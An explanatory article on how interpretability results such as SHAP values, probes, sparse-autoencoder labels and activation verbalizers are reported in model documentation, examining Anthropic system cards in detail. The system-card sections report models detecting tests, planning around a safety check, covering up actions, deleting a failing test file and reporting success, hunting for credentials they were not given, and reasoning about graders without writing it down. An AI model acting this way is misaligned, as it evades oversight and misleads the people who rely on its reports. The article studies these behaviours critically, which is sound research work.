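# Reporting interpretability results and their uncertainty to non-specialists in model documentation and audits

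## What do interpretability methods produce, and who has to read the results?

A machine-learning model learns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, so its developers can measure how often it is right and still not know what it relies on. Interpretability research tries to establish why and how the model produces its outputs. An interpretability finding is a claim about this, drawn from the model's inputs, gradients (how sharply the output responds to a small change in each input) or internal activity.

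Specialists compute these findings, but many of the people who act on them have no training in interpretability. They include bank executives choosing a credit model, regulators, doctors reading a risk score, and applicants whom a bank turned down. They usually see a finding as a few sentences or a chart.

An early case shows why interpretability results are worth reporting to non-specialists. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of its test messages right. The words "Posting", "Host" and "Re" drove its verdict on one message. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group, so the classifier had learned a quirk of the collection. A manager about to adopt the classifier could not have seen this from its accuracy, but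 one plain sentence about it would probably have changed their mind.

### Scores for the inputs

A local explanation covers a single prediction, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole, for example by ranking the features (input columns such as income) that matter most across all of a bank's applicants. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a feature can matter overall but not in a given case, or the reverse, so a global ranking does not explain why the bank refused a particular applicant.

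Many local explanations are feature attributions, which divide a model's prediction for one case among the features, giving each a score. The division starts from a baseline, which is either a reference input or an average. For images, the baseline can be an all-black picture, which *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) gives as an example of an uninformative input with a score near zero.

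*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the SHAP value. The calculation starts from the average prediction, reveals the case's features one at a time, and records how far the expected prediction moves at each step. The size of a step can depend on which features came before it, so SHAP uses a rule from game theory that averages each feature's steps over every possible order. The result is one signed number per feature, which is that feature's share of the gap between this prediction and the average one.

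In a hypothetical example, a bank's model predicts an average default risk of 0.20 for loan applicants, which means that 20 in 100 would fail to repay. For one applicant, it predicts a risk of 0.47.

| Invented loan example | SHAP value | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk (baseline) | | 0.20 |
| Debt ratio | +0.15 | 0.35 |
| Missed payments | +0.10 | 0.45 |
| Short account history | +0.05 | 0.50 |
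| Income | −0.03 | 0.47 |

The +0.15 for debt ratio is the average change it makes to the prediction across all 24 orders in which the four features can be added. The four values sum to 0.27, the gap between 0.47 and 0.20. Lundberg and Lee call this adding-up property local accuracy. The method requires it by definition, so a chart whose bars add up confirms only that the arithmetic is right. The values describe the model's calculation, not the causes of default.

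LIME, the method Ribeiro and colleagues used on the newsgroup messages, takes one case, makes many altered copies and collects the model's prediction for each. It then fits a simple weighted formula to those predictions, giving more influence to copies closer to the original, and returns a few features with weights for or against the prediction. In the LIME paper's medical example, the output for a "flu" prediction lists sneezing and headache in favour and the absence of fatigue against. A LIME chart for the invented applicant could look like a SHAP chart, with bars pointing left and right. But Lundberg and Lee show that LIME's usual settings do not guarantee local accuracy, so its bars may not add up to 0.27.

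Gradient methods work on neural networks and don't need altered copies of the input. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) took an image and a class label, computed how strongly a small change in each pixel would affect the score for that class, and drew the sizes of those effects as a picture called a saliency map. For text, the equivalent is highlighted words.

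Plain gradients can miss a feature that affected the model's output. Suppose the bank's model stops raising its risk estimate once debt passes a certain level. For an applicant far above that level, a small change in debt doesn't change the estimate, so debt gets a score of zero even though it drove the estimate up. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) addresses this problem with integrated gradients, which add up the gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input. These scores sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline.

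### Reading a language model's internal activity

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) links attribution methods to the question of why a model made a particular decision. As models grew more general, some researchers began studying how a model solves a whole class of problems. In large language models, the systems behind chatbots, they examine activations, which are long lists of numbers the model computes as it turns the words it receives into the words it produces.

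The simplest tool is a probe, which *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes as a classifier trained to predict some property from a model's internal representations. Researchers train it on labelled activations, such as those from prompts marked by whether they led to a refusal. The probe then produces predictions for new activations, which come with an accuracy figure.

A probe finds only what someone thought to label. Inspecting single neurons doesn't easily solve this problem because, as Sharkey and colleagues report, one neuron tends to respond to several different kinds of thing. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions, called SAE features, drawn from a large set. A person or another model then looks at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a label for it, so the words a reader sees come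 from the labelling, not from the network itself. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) notes that methods with labelled training data often outperform SAEs.

An activation verbalizer is a language model that researchers train to describe another model's activations in ordinary language. It produces a few paragraphs for each activation, without separate labels. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built such verbalizers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Because nobody has a correct description of an activation to check against, they paired the verbalizer with a second model that rebuilds the activation from the description alone, and rewarded descriptions that led to a close rebuild. The trained pairs recovered 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

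A description can score well on that test and still contain falsehoods. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a companion article for general readers, shows a description that attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a prompt that didn't contain it. It is also unclear how much of a description comes from the inspected model and how much from the verbalizer's own training. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that a verbalizer may need training on the same kind of data as the model it inspects. This could be a problem for a tool like the one in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), which uses one decoder to describe models from several families.

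### Correlation and cause

A probe's accuracy and an SAE label both rest on correlations. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) grade such evidence on computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. Their worked example is a language model's refusal of a harmful request.

On the lowest rung, a researcher observes that the activations at some layer of the network predict whether the model will refuse. The researcher can then report that "refusal is decodable from this layer", but not that "this layer computes refusal", because something earlier in the network could drive both the activations and the refusals. On the middle rung, the researcher alters the activations and the refusal rate changes. The researcher can now report that "intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions", but still not that "this is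 the refusal mechanism", and the result may not hold for new ways of getting round the refusal. The top rung concerns whether the model would have refused a particular prompt if its activations had been different.

Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the rung above, but Joshi and colleagues argue that interpretability papers often make such claims anyway. Changing "predicts" to "controls" between drafts of a summary can be enough to introduce this error, and a reader outside the field may well not notice.

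Steering provides evidence for the middle rung. Researchers add an internal direction to the model's activity, or remove it, and check whether the model's behaviour changes. In a test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and the model ended the second with "rabbit". The verbalizer's description already mentioned a rabbit before the second line began. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activity at that one point. When the added difference was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

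So the activity that the verbalizer described does influence the rhyme. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd. The researchers suggested several possible causes, including an imperfect reconstruction of the activation. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that carry out SAE research, requires an intervention to shift the meaning precisely, not just visibly, without ruining the text or its format.

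### The documents and their readers

A model card is a short standard document on a model's purpose, test results and limits. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, publish a much longer system card on capabilities and safety before release. An audit report is a written assessment of a model by a party assigned to check it. That party may work for the developer, as when Anthropic's researchers used verbalizers in their pre-deployment audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Some documents stay inside a firm. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) reports that model builders and auditors in heavily regulated industries sometimes write a "model white paper" together early in a project to explain each feature and why its use should not break the law.

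Hong and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies and grouped the people involved with a model by role. Builders design and test the model. Breakers, who may be domain experts, product managers or auditors, look for its faults using knowledge that the builders lack. Consumers, such as doctors and loan officers, use its output in their work. One person can fill several of these roles. Seventeen of the 22 interviewees called themselves data scientists or machine-learning engineers, so the study's account of breakers and consumers is largely the builders' view of them.

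Readers of a model card or audit report have more specific roles. An executive wants to know whether to adopt the model and what could go wrong. The deployer, the organisation that uses the model and is responsible for how it is used, needs to know under which conditions it fails. A regulator asks whether the model complies with the law and whether anyone can verify the answer. Clinicians ask about a particular patient. One health-care interviewee told Hong and colleagues that physicians almost always seek an explanation of the prediction, and another added that they would rather learn which aspects of the patient they could change. The affected person wants to know why they received their outcome and what they can do about it. The interviews mention affected people only indirectly, as customers to whom bank staff explain an outcome.

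Even within one firm, teams can want different things from an explanation. Jiang and Senge (2021), in *On Two XAI Cultures*, describe a US consumer lender where one of them interned for eight months. The machine-learning team wanted explanations to debug the model. The compliance team wanted evidence that it did not discriminate against protected groups, and the lawyers wanted to judge whether it covered every scenario that the law implies. The invented applicant's four SHAP values might help an engineer find a fault, but they don't show how the model treats one group of applicants compared with another.

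### Where meaning can get lost

Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* that the trouble arises when engineers hand their results to decision-makers. Engineers deliver a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have given a rationale, while decision-makers want to know how the prediction would change under a feasible intervention and whether they can trust the data. This argument is based on project experience rather than measurement, but it fits what the lender's teams asked for.

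Losses can begin much earlier, when software computes the score. Exact SHAP values are hard to compute, so programs approximate them, often by treating features as independent, even though features such as debt ratio and missed payments are probably related. More is lost if nobody estimates the resulting error. LIME draws its altered copies at random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) traces part of the uncertainty in LIME's output to that sampling. A data scientist in finance told Hong and colleagues that LIME gave very different results on each run. A single bar chart doesn't show that variation.

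The output of one interpretability method doesn't show what another method would have produced. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of zero for both and inputs of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients assigns the whole result to the input of 1, while the averaging rule behind SHAP assigns half to each input. Both divisions add up to the function's output of 1, and they concede that preferring either one is somewhat subjective.

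The research paper on Anthropic's verbalizers has "Explanations of LLM Activations" in its title, while the headline of the companion article, published the same day, includes "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". Someone who reads only that headline takes away a stronger claim than the method supports. Further down, Anthropic warns that the descriptions can be wrong and says that its researchers read them for themes and look for independent confirmation.

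Even a carefully worded result may not be useful to its reader. Jiang and Senge describe compliance and legal staff who could draw a bell curve and roughly explain standard deviation, but who they judged would have needed extensive teaching to follow SHAP summary plots. A manager at the invented bank may understand "+0.15 for debt ratio" exactly as the engineers meant it and still not know whether it is a reason to delay the launch, recheck the debt data or carry on as planned.

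## What do model cards and system cards say about interpretability today?

The model card template that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. None of them requires an explanation of why the model produces its outputs. The "factors" section covers the groups of people, instruments and conditions across which performance may vary, rather than the reasons for an output. Under the template, developers also report confidence intervals for performance figures where they can. A bank that filled it in for the invented loan model would report how often the model was wrong, and for which applicants, but would not have to mention debt ratio.

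Later proposals addressed explanations to some extent. Saliency cards, which Boggust and colleagues introduced in 2023, document a saliency method instead of a model. They record, for example, whether the method gives the same map every time and whether the map changes when the model does. This helps an engineer choose a method, but it doesn't tell a doctor what a particular map means. Nvidia's model cards include an explainability sub-card, but most of the sub-card's fields are for plain descriptions, such as how the model works and its technical limits. The next section covers another proposal, Explanation Cards, along with attribution scores.

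Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, built a reporting layer that gathers a model's scattered test results into one record, with one view for researchers and another for policy readers. They based its contents on 52 papers on evaluation practice and refined it through interviews with practitioners. The items cover a test from design to publication and include validity, contamination of the test data and replication. No group of items is devoted to explanations.

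No one appears to have counted how many published cards contain interpretability findings. The closest figures come from Reuel and colleagues, who examined more than 100,000 ordinary test results for 5,816 models. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one setting that another team would need to reproduce the result. For 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs, only one party had reported any results. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half the cases. Outsiders can rerun many of these tests, but usually only the developer can repeat work on the internal activity of a model whose weights are private.

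### Anthropic's cards before Mythos Preview

Anthropic's system cards include white-box evidence, which comes from inside the model rather than from its outputs. This evidence is part of the alignment assessment, which examines whether the model behaves as its developer intends.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, drew on an early activation verbalizer, which the company then called an activation oracle. During the audit, the tool helped researchers investigate why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was "really" Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, which paired prompts translated into English with replies still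 in the original language.

This is about as good as such evidence gets. The description was only a lead, but it pointed to training data that people could inspect. Most of the findings in the later cards have nothing equivalent to check against.

### The Mythos Preview card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, has more than 240 pages, about 30 of them on white-box analysis. The abstract contains no interpretability results, but the list of key findings at the start of the alignment chapter includes three. According to that list, the model privately considers that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts, occasionally reasons during training about how a grader will score it without writing this down, and often recognises that an action is forbidden while taking it. The evidence and most of the caveats appear about 50 pages later.

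The white-box pages first describe the methods. Anthropic trained its sparse autoencoder on one layer about two-thirds of the way through the network, so it may miss what the model computes in other layers. The researchers also used emotion vectors, which are internal directions they found by comparing the model's activity on stories about characters who feel a given emotion. A "peaceful" vector therefore represents the concept of peacefulness and isn't evidence that the model feels peaceful. They found persona vectors by similarly comparing models prompted to act with different personalities.

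Anthropic warns that the verbalizer may invent details, but regards consistent mentions of a concept, especially at several points in the text, as "solid evidence" that the model represents that concept. The card appeared a month before the paper by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explaining how the company trains its verbalizers, so the card's first readers had to take the method largely on trust.

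The researchers ran these analyses on various early versions of Mythos Preview, whose behaviour may not represent that of the final version. This caveat comes last in the list, but it is probably the most important one for readers interested in the released model.

The labels on SAE features should also be interpreted carefully. In one training episode, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. While it considered this, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. Anthropic then refers to an implied restriction that the model "internally represents as morally wrong". That goes further than the observation that a feature with this label was active. The researchers found the episode by flagging transcripts in which a feature's peak activity reached the 99th percentile of a reference set, dropping groups with an uninteresting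 cause, such as fiction, and reading the most worrying of the rest. Examples found this way can show that something happens, but not how often.

### What the steering experiments support

The card's best causal evidence concerns destructive actions, by which Anthropic means hard-to-reverse operations that the user had not properly authorised. The researchers took real transcripts from internal use, cut each one off just before the destructive step, and had the model continue from there. They then repeated this while strengthening or weakening an internal direction.

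Strengthening vectors for calm, positive emotions such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Strengthening vectors for frustration and paranoia, or persona vectors for "perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical", had the opposite effect. In unsteered transcripts, the positive emotion vectors were also more active just before destructive actions than before harmless steps in similar sessions. The card's evidence from correlation and intervention, the two lower rungs of Pearl's ladder, is therefore consistent.

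Anthropic's charts show these effects with 95% confidence intervals. If researchers repeated an experiment many times and calculated such an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Anthropic's intervals reflect how much the effect varied between scenarios. They don't account for the possibility that "peaceful" is a poor name for the direction. They also don't account for the possibility that the effect is different in the released model, because the researchers ran these experiments on an earlier version in which the problem was more pronounced.

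Anthropic calls the emotion result somewhat unexpected and suspects a parallel with people, in whom negative feelings can lead to rumination and a weaker sense of agency. It words this as a guess, and none of the experiments tests it. Elsewhere the company writes "we speculate" before suggesting that the model's desire to achieve the user's goal outweighed its assessment of the risk. A summary that left out "we speculate" would present a guess about motive as a finding.

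Another experiment shows the risk of reporting a feature by its label alone. In one session, the model searched for credentials it had not been given, and a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search. Weakening the feature reduced this behaviour, but so did strengthening it, because the model began to refuse the task as unsafe. In some other settings, moderate strengthening made the misbehaviour more common, while further strengthening led the model to refuse.

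Anthropic believes that the feature carries both the idea of the forbidden act and a negative connotation. As evidence, it reports that the ten emotion vectors most similar to the feature are all negative. However, the similarity is slight, at 0.13 for the closest three on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the same direction. The 95% bands on this chart come from repeated samples of a single transcript, so even a narrow band wouldn't show that other transcripts behave the same way. Someone who reads that "a feature for unsafe code was active" can't tell whether the feature made the unsafe act more likely or less.

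### Where the 29% comes from

Developers test a model to learn how it will behave in use. The tests are less informative if the model detects that it is being tested, which researchers call "evaluation awareness", and behaves better as a result. This awareness is "verbalized" if it is stated in the model's answer or written reasoning, and "latent" if white-box methods suggest it.

Anthropic looked for both kinds in its automated behavioural audits, in which another AI system plays the user and tries to draw out bad behaviour. The researchers first removed transcripts whose scenario or instructions mentioned testing or monitoring. They then applied the verbalizer at the marker that opens each of the model's turns, and graded its descriptions for signs that the model took the conversation for a test. The results depend heavily on what one counts.

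| What Anthropic counted | Share showing evaluation awareness |
|---|---|
| Single turns in the filtered audits | 7.6%, with a further 9.4% ambiguous and 83.0% showing none |
| Conversation branches in the audits | 28.7% with unverbalized awareness (71.3% had none) |
| Full audit investigations | A majority, with some latent awareness |
| Single turns in ordinary coding sessions | About 0.3% (7 of roughly 2,700), all latent |

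A branch is everything the model sees as one conversation, and one investigation can contain several. The "about 29%" in the key findings is probably the 28.7% of branches, rounded, although Anthropic doesn't say so explicitly. The 29% that commentators quote and the 7.6% given further on are therefore percentages of different units, and neither is a mistake.

Awareness that appears in a small share of turns can appear in a large share of conversations. For illustration, if every turn had an independent 7.6% chance of showing awareness, a four-turn conversation would show it at least once about 27% of the time, and a five-turn conversation about 33% of the time.

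The wording of the key finding makes the confusion worse. It refers to "transcripts", but the share is over half for transcripts of full investigations. Anthropic thinks this higher figure may come partly from debriefing conversations late in some investigations, which discuss evaluation more openly. The phrase "privately considers" is also too strong, because latent awareness is defined by what the white-box methods suggest.

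The comparison with coding sessions is some evidence that the verbalizer doesn't flag every session as a test. But those sessions differ from the audits in subject matter, as well as being real. Anthropic acknowledges that false alarms could be more common in real conversations with higher stakes.

The company also built a probe for evaluation awareness and found it noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer's results, so it chose four illustrative examples that both methods had flagged. In one, a fictional company had instructed the model to include sponsored products in cooking advice without telling the user, and the verbalizer's output described a test of "advertising integrity". The agreement between the two methods makes these four cases more believable but doesn't support the percentages, which are based on the verbalizer and the written text. The key findings don't include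 the weak correlation.

Anthropic considers the 29% rate low enough to conclude, with its other evidence, that it has a reasonably comprehensive understanding of how the model behaves in unusual cases. It had never applied the method to an earlier model, so it had nothing to compare the rate with, and it doesn't say what rate would have been too high.

A steering experiment gives better evidence on whether awareness affects behaviour. The researchers suppressed three internal directions related to testing and monitoring in an early version of the model, and compared the results with those for random directions. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, mostly as cooperation with misuse, with limited effects on power-seeking and self-preservation. Even then, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 without steering. A fair one-sentence summary is that the audits may somewhat understate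 how readily the model helps with misuse. That is more useful to a deployer than the 29% figure, but the key findings don't include it.

### When two methods told different stories

In one episode from the Anthropic card, a safety check stopped the model from writing a setting that would have loosened restrictions. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then planned a way around it. As it wrote out the plan, SAE features related to policy violation, evasion and secrecy became active, although the text mentioned none of these. The verbalizer, however, described the workaround as legitimately required by the task. The safety check caught the second attempt, and the model then wrote a clean version.

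Taken alone, the features suggest that the model knows it is doing wrong, while the verbalizer's descriptions suggest that it thinks it is doing its job. Anthropic reconciled the two by interpreting the features more narrowly, as tracking the fact that the model is circumventing a check and not a belief that doing so is wrong. This reading is sensible and fits both results, but Anthropic reports no test of it for this episode, and the verbalizer may simply have picked up the model's justification.

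The start of the chapter leaves out the narrower claim. It lists what appears to be the same episode as one of three examples of the model covering up its actions. Anthropic writes that white-box analysis of these episodes indicates that the model versions involved "were aware their actions were deceptive". That statement is stronger than the analysis of the blocked setting supports. The detailed accounts of two other cover-ups support it better, because in both cases the features and the verbalizer pointed towards avoiding detection or suspicion.

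The two methods gave similarly conflicting results about whether the model was reasoning about a grader. In a training episode, the model deleted a test file that its own fix had broken, then reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbalizer described reasoning about a grader across roughly 10% of the text, but no SAE feature for grader awareness was active. Anthropic trusted the verbalizer's output and suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned such a feature. It also notes that it didn't test whether the reasoning about graders affected what the model did.

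Anthropic treated a missing feature differently in another case. The model ran a search that was too broad and found an answer it had been told not to look up. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the slip was an accident. But this is weak evidence if the autoencoder can lack a feature for a whole concept. An accident is still plausible, because the model was debugging an unrelated problem at the time.

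### How much does a verbalizer invent?

Several of these conclusions depend on descriptions that may be partly made up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues study this through the descriptions' claims about the text the model has read, which anyone can check against that text. They find that false claims usually fit the theme of the text but are wrong about the specifics. If a passage mentions a historical dynasty, for instance, the description may name a king who doesn't appear in it. A claim that recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring words is more likely to be true, which gives some support to Anthropic's rule of looking for repetition.

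This check doesn't work for the claims that matter most in a system card. The text of a conversation can show whether it mentions a king, but not whether the model suspected a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they have no ground truth for this, so they check the verbalizer indirectly, by comparing inputs that the model should be more or less likely to take for tests. The verbalizer reports test awareness more often on evaluation transcripts than on real traffic, and less often after the researchers rewrite a test to be more realistic.

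They conclude that the method can identify unspoken evaluation awareness. Their evidence supports comparisons between sets of conversations better than it supports any single percentage, because a measure can rank the sets correctly and still be consistently too high or too low. A system card could reasonably report that awareness was far more common in audits than in coding sessions. The exact figure of 7.6% deserves less weight, and Anthropic reports it without an interval.

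The researchers also ran a test for which they knew the right answer, in which AI agents investigated a model deliberately trained to misbehave for an earlier study. Agents with access to verbalizer descriptions found the root cause of the misbehavior more often than agents using the comparison methods. The team has released its training code and trained verbalizers for several open models, so outsiders can examine the method, though not its results on Claude.

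### Was the verdict on Opus 4.8 too confident?

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published on 28 May, opens its summary with the conclusion that the model does not advance the capability frontier. Anthropic rated the alignment risk as very low, though higher than for models before Mythos Preview. One criticism is that the card states verdicts like this with more confidence than its methods justify.

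Part of the criticism concerns the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Developers often monitor this text for signs of trouble. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card of August 2025, for example, describes a monitor that checked it for deception. Because this evidence comes from what the model wrote, it can't reveal reasoning that the model didn't write out.

The Opus 4.8 results suggest that the gap could be substantial. In about 0.1% of training episodes, the model's written reasoning included speculation about satisfying a grader in ways that departed from the task. The verbalizer indicated some awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, and an attempt to exploit the grader in about 0.5%. The 0.5% figure is the fairer one to compare with 0.1%, but the comparison is still loose because the 0.5% depends on how the researchers worded their instructions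 and includes cases that Anthropic considers benign. Both figures come from training, so they may not describe the finished model.

If the verbalizer is right, people who monitor the written reasoning miss most of this behaviour, though the behaviour may be mostly harmless. If it is wrong, the tool meant to catch what the written reasoning leaves out is unreliable. The card doesn't contain enough evidence to show which of these is true, so a verdict of "very low" is harder to justify.

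When the researchers suppressed evaluation awareness in Opus 4.8, cooperation with misuse, unprompted deception and important omissions all increased moderately. Anthropic's benign interpretation is that awareness of a test may make the model slightly more honest and thorough. If so, some of the honesty measured in tests depends on the model noticing them. Suppressing one meaningless direction as a control reduced the model's stated suspicions about as much as suppressing the evaluation-awareness directions, so the drop in suspicions may come partly from disturbing the model at all.

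Critics also object that the models doing the judging were closely related to the one being tested. Opus 4.7 summarised the training transcripts. In the audits, one model questioned Opus 4.8 and another scored it, with Mythos Preview and a variant of Opus 4.7 in those roles. These models may share Opus 4.8's blind spots, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Anthropic partly addresses these worries in the card. It accepts that the chain of thought alone may not be enough to detect grader awareness, but adds that Opus 4.8 is poor at following instructions about what to include in its reasoning, which suggests that it would also struggle to hide something there on purpose. Two outside organisations, the UK's AI Security Institute and Andon Labs, also ran their own tests. These points ease the worry about deliberate concealment and, to some extent, the one about related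 judges, but they don't help with reasoning that never gets written down. That gap doesn't show that Opus 4.8 is unsafe, but it does make the word "very" hard to justify.

### What reaches the summaries of later cards

Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on 25 June because the summary gave the alignment risk as "low" and the body gave it as "very low". Until then, anyone who read only the summary saw a higher risk rating than the one the company had reached.

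Developers often correct these documents after publication. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 records a benchmark chart that had shown scores from the wrong test set. In the Mythos Preview card, the company removed a quotation it had attributed to the wrong model. An auditor who cites a card should therefore give the date of the copy.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, raised the risk rating from very low to low. The summary attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the company disclosed incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations, and doesn't cite a white-box finding. Three weeks later, the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at low. The section on deployment decisions considers whether an interpretability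 finding should be able to change such a rating.

Anthropic released the newest models in the series on 9 November with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Their system card has drawn a complaint similar to the one about Opus 4.8, but about a different verdict. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi tentatively accepts that misalignment risk is low but disputes Anthropic's confidence about how much the model speeds up AI research. The post cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, that AI has made AI research at Anthropic about 1.9 times faster. The estimate is for a different internal model, which thezvi considers reasonably close in capability.

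Evaluation awareness has become a more visible problem. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that both new models said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were in a test. Anthropic said this makes behaviour in real use harder to predict, and listed interpretability research among the other sources of evidence it uses. Readers can't compare this result with the 29% for Mythos Preview, because it concerns suspicions the models expressed, while the 29% appears to count awareness that a verbalizer inferred and the model left unsaid.

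## What does an attribution score allow a report to say?

The labels on a language model's internal features can lead readers to infer more than the researchers observed. SHAP values can also mislead readers, even though each one is a number with an exact definition. A report that gives only the number leaves readers to guess the definition, which is narrower than most of them would expect.

### What one SHAP value means

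For a model f with d features and a person x, this equation expresses how SHAP values add up to a prediction:

f(x) = E[f(X)] + φ₁(x) + φ₂(x) + … + φ_d(x)

Here f(x) is the prediction for this person, E[f(X)] is the average prediction, and each φ is one feature's SHAP value. For the invented loan applicant, this gives 0.47 = 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05 − 0.03.

A second formula produces each share. It runs over every possible group S of the other features, including the empty group:

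φⱼ(x) = sum over all S of w(S) × [v(S with j) − v(S)]

To compute v(S), the software keeps the person's own values for the features in S, takes the remaining values from other people in the data, and averages the resulting predictions. The term in brackets is the change in that average when the software also fixes feature j at the person's value. The weight w(S) is the fraction of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before j. It equals |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!, where |S| is the number of features in S.

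The invented loan model has four features, so SHAP makes eight comparisons for the debt ratio. The comparisons with none and with all three of the other features fixed each get a weight of 1/4, and the remaining six get 1/12 each. The weighted average is +0.15, the same as the average change over all 24 orders in which the features can be added.

The value also depends on whose average is used as the baseline. If the bank compared the applicant only with people it had approved, all four shares could change, even though the model and the applicant stayed the same. A report should therefore name the comparison group.

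### Do similar people get similar scores?

In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) argue that whoever supplies an explanation should also state which conclusions it supports. Their explanation cards add this information to the output of a method such as SHAP.

In the paper's main example, a doctor uses a model that predicts chronic heart disease. The patient is 43, and the SHAP value for age is −0.22. The doctor may assume that similar patients of about the same age have similar values. In one of the paper's plots, most patients around 43 do have values between −0.3 and −0.1. In another, the patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data have both positive and negative values, even when they are almost the same age. The doctor can't tell from the −0.22 alone which situation applies.

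Günther and colleagues call SHAP values locally stable if, for everyone in a stated region around a patient, each feature's SHAP value stays within a stated tolerance of the patient's own. SHAP values can be stable in this sense only where the model's predictions are also stable. The SHAP values and the baseline add up to the prediction, so no prediction in the region can differ from the patient's by more than the sum of the tolerances.

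The paper also proves that locally stable values are "informative" in the mathematical sense that the explanation reveals at least something about the model's behaviour. This requirement is weak. For predictions between 0 and 1, the tolerances need only add up to less than the prediction, or to less than one minus the prediction. The invented applicant's prediction is 0.47, so a total tolerance of 0.50 would pass, although it would allow a similar applicant to have almost any risk, from 0 to 0.97. A report should therefore state the region and the tolerances, because the word "stable" alone could mean very little. Error bars, which the next section covers, instead describe how precisely the software computed the score.

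### What would happen if the feature changed?

If debt has a SHAP value of +0.15, clearing the debt might not lower the prediction by 0.15, though many readers will assume it would. Suppose a smaller, invented loan model adds 0.20 to the risk only when an applicant has both high debt and missed payments. Half of all applicants have high debt and half have missed payments, independently of each other, so the average addition is 0.05. For an applicant with both, the prediction is 0.15 above average. SHAP splits that 0.15 equally between the two features because they play identical roles, so each gets 0.075. But clearing the debt would lower this applicant's prediction by 0.20.

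The problem arises because the two features interact. An additive model has no interactions because its prediction is a sum of terms that each depend on one feature, so a feature's SHAP value is its term minus that term's average. Even then, the effect of changing a feature is the difference between two SHAP values. If high debt adds 0.10 to the prediction and half of applicants have it, its SHAP value is +0.05 for those with high debt and −0.05 for those without, and clearing the debt lowers the prediction by 0.10.

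The doctor in the heart example could make the same mistake with a dependence plot, which shows one feature's SHAP values for many patients. The 43-year-old has a negative value for age and a 53-year-old has a value of zero, so the doctor may conclude that the model would give the younger patient a higher risk at 53. If the dots keep rising with age, the doctor may also conclude that predicted risk always rises with age. Both conclusions follow only if the model is additive.

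Günther and colleagues show a case where the plot is misleading. The SHAP values for age rise from younger to older patients, but when the researchers raise one patient's age and hold everything else fixed, the prediction falls. The plot shows only age's share of the prediction, and changing age can also change other features' shares. For instance, the model might treat chest pain during exercise as a risk only in patients above a certain age.

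Few real models are additive, but a model can be nearly additive for people who resemble one another. To measure this, Günther and colleagues calculate how much a feature's SHAP value varies among people with the same value of that feature. If this variance averages at most ε for every feature within a group, an additive model can reproduce the predictions for that group with a mean squared error of at most d²ε, where d is the number of features.

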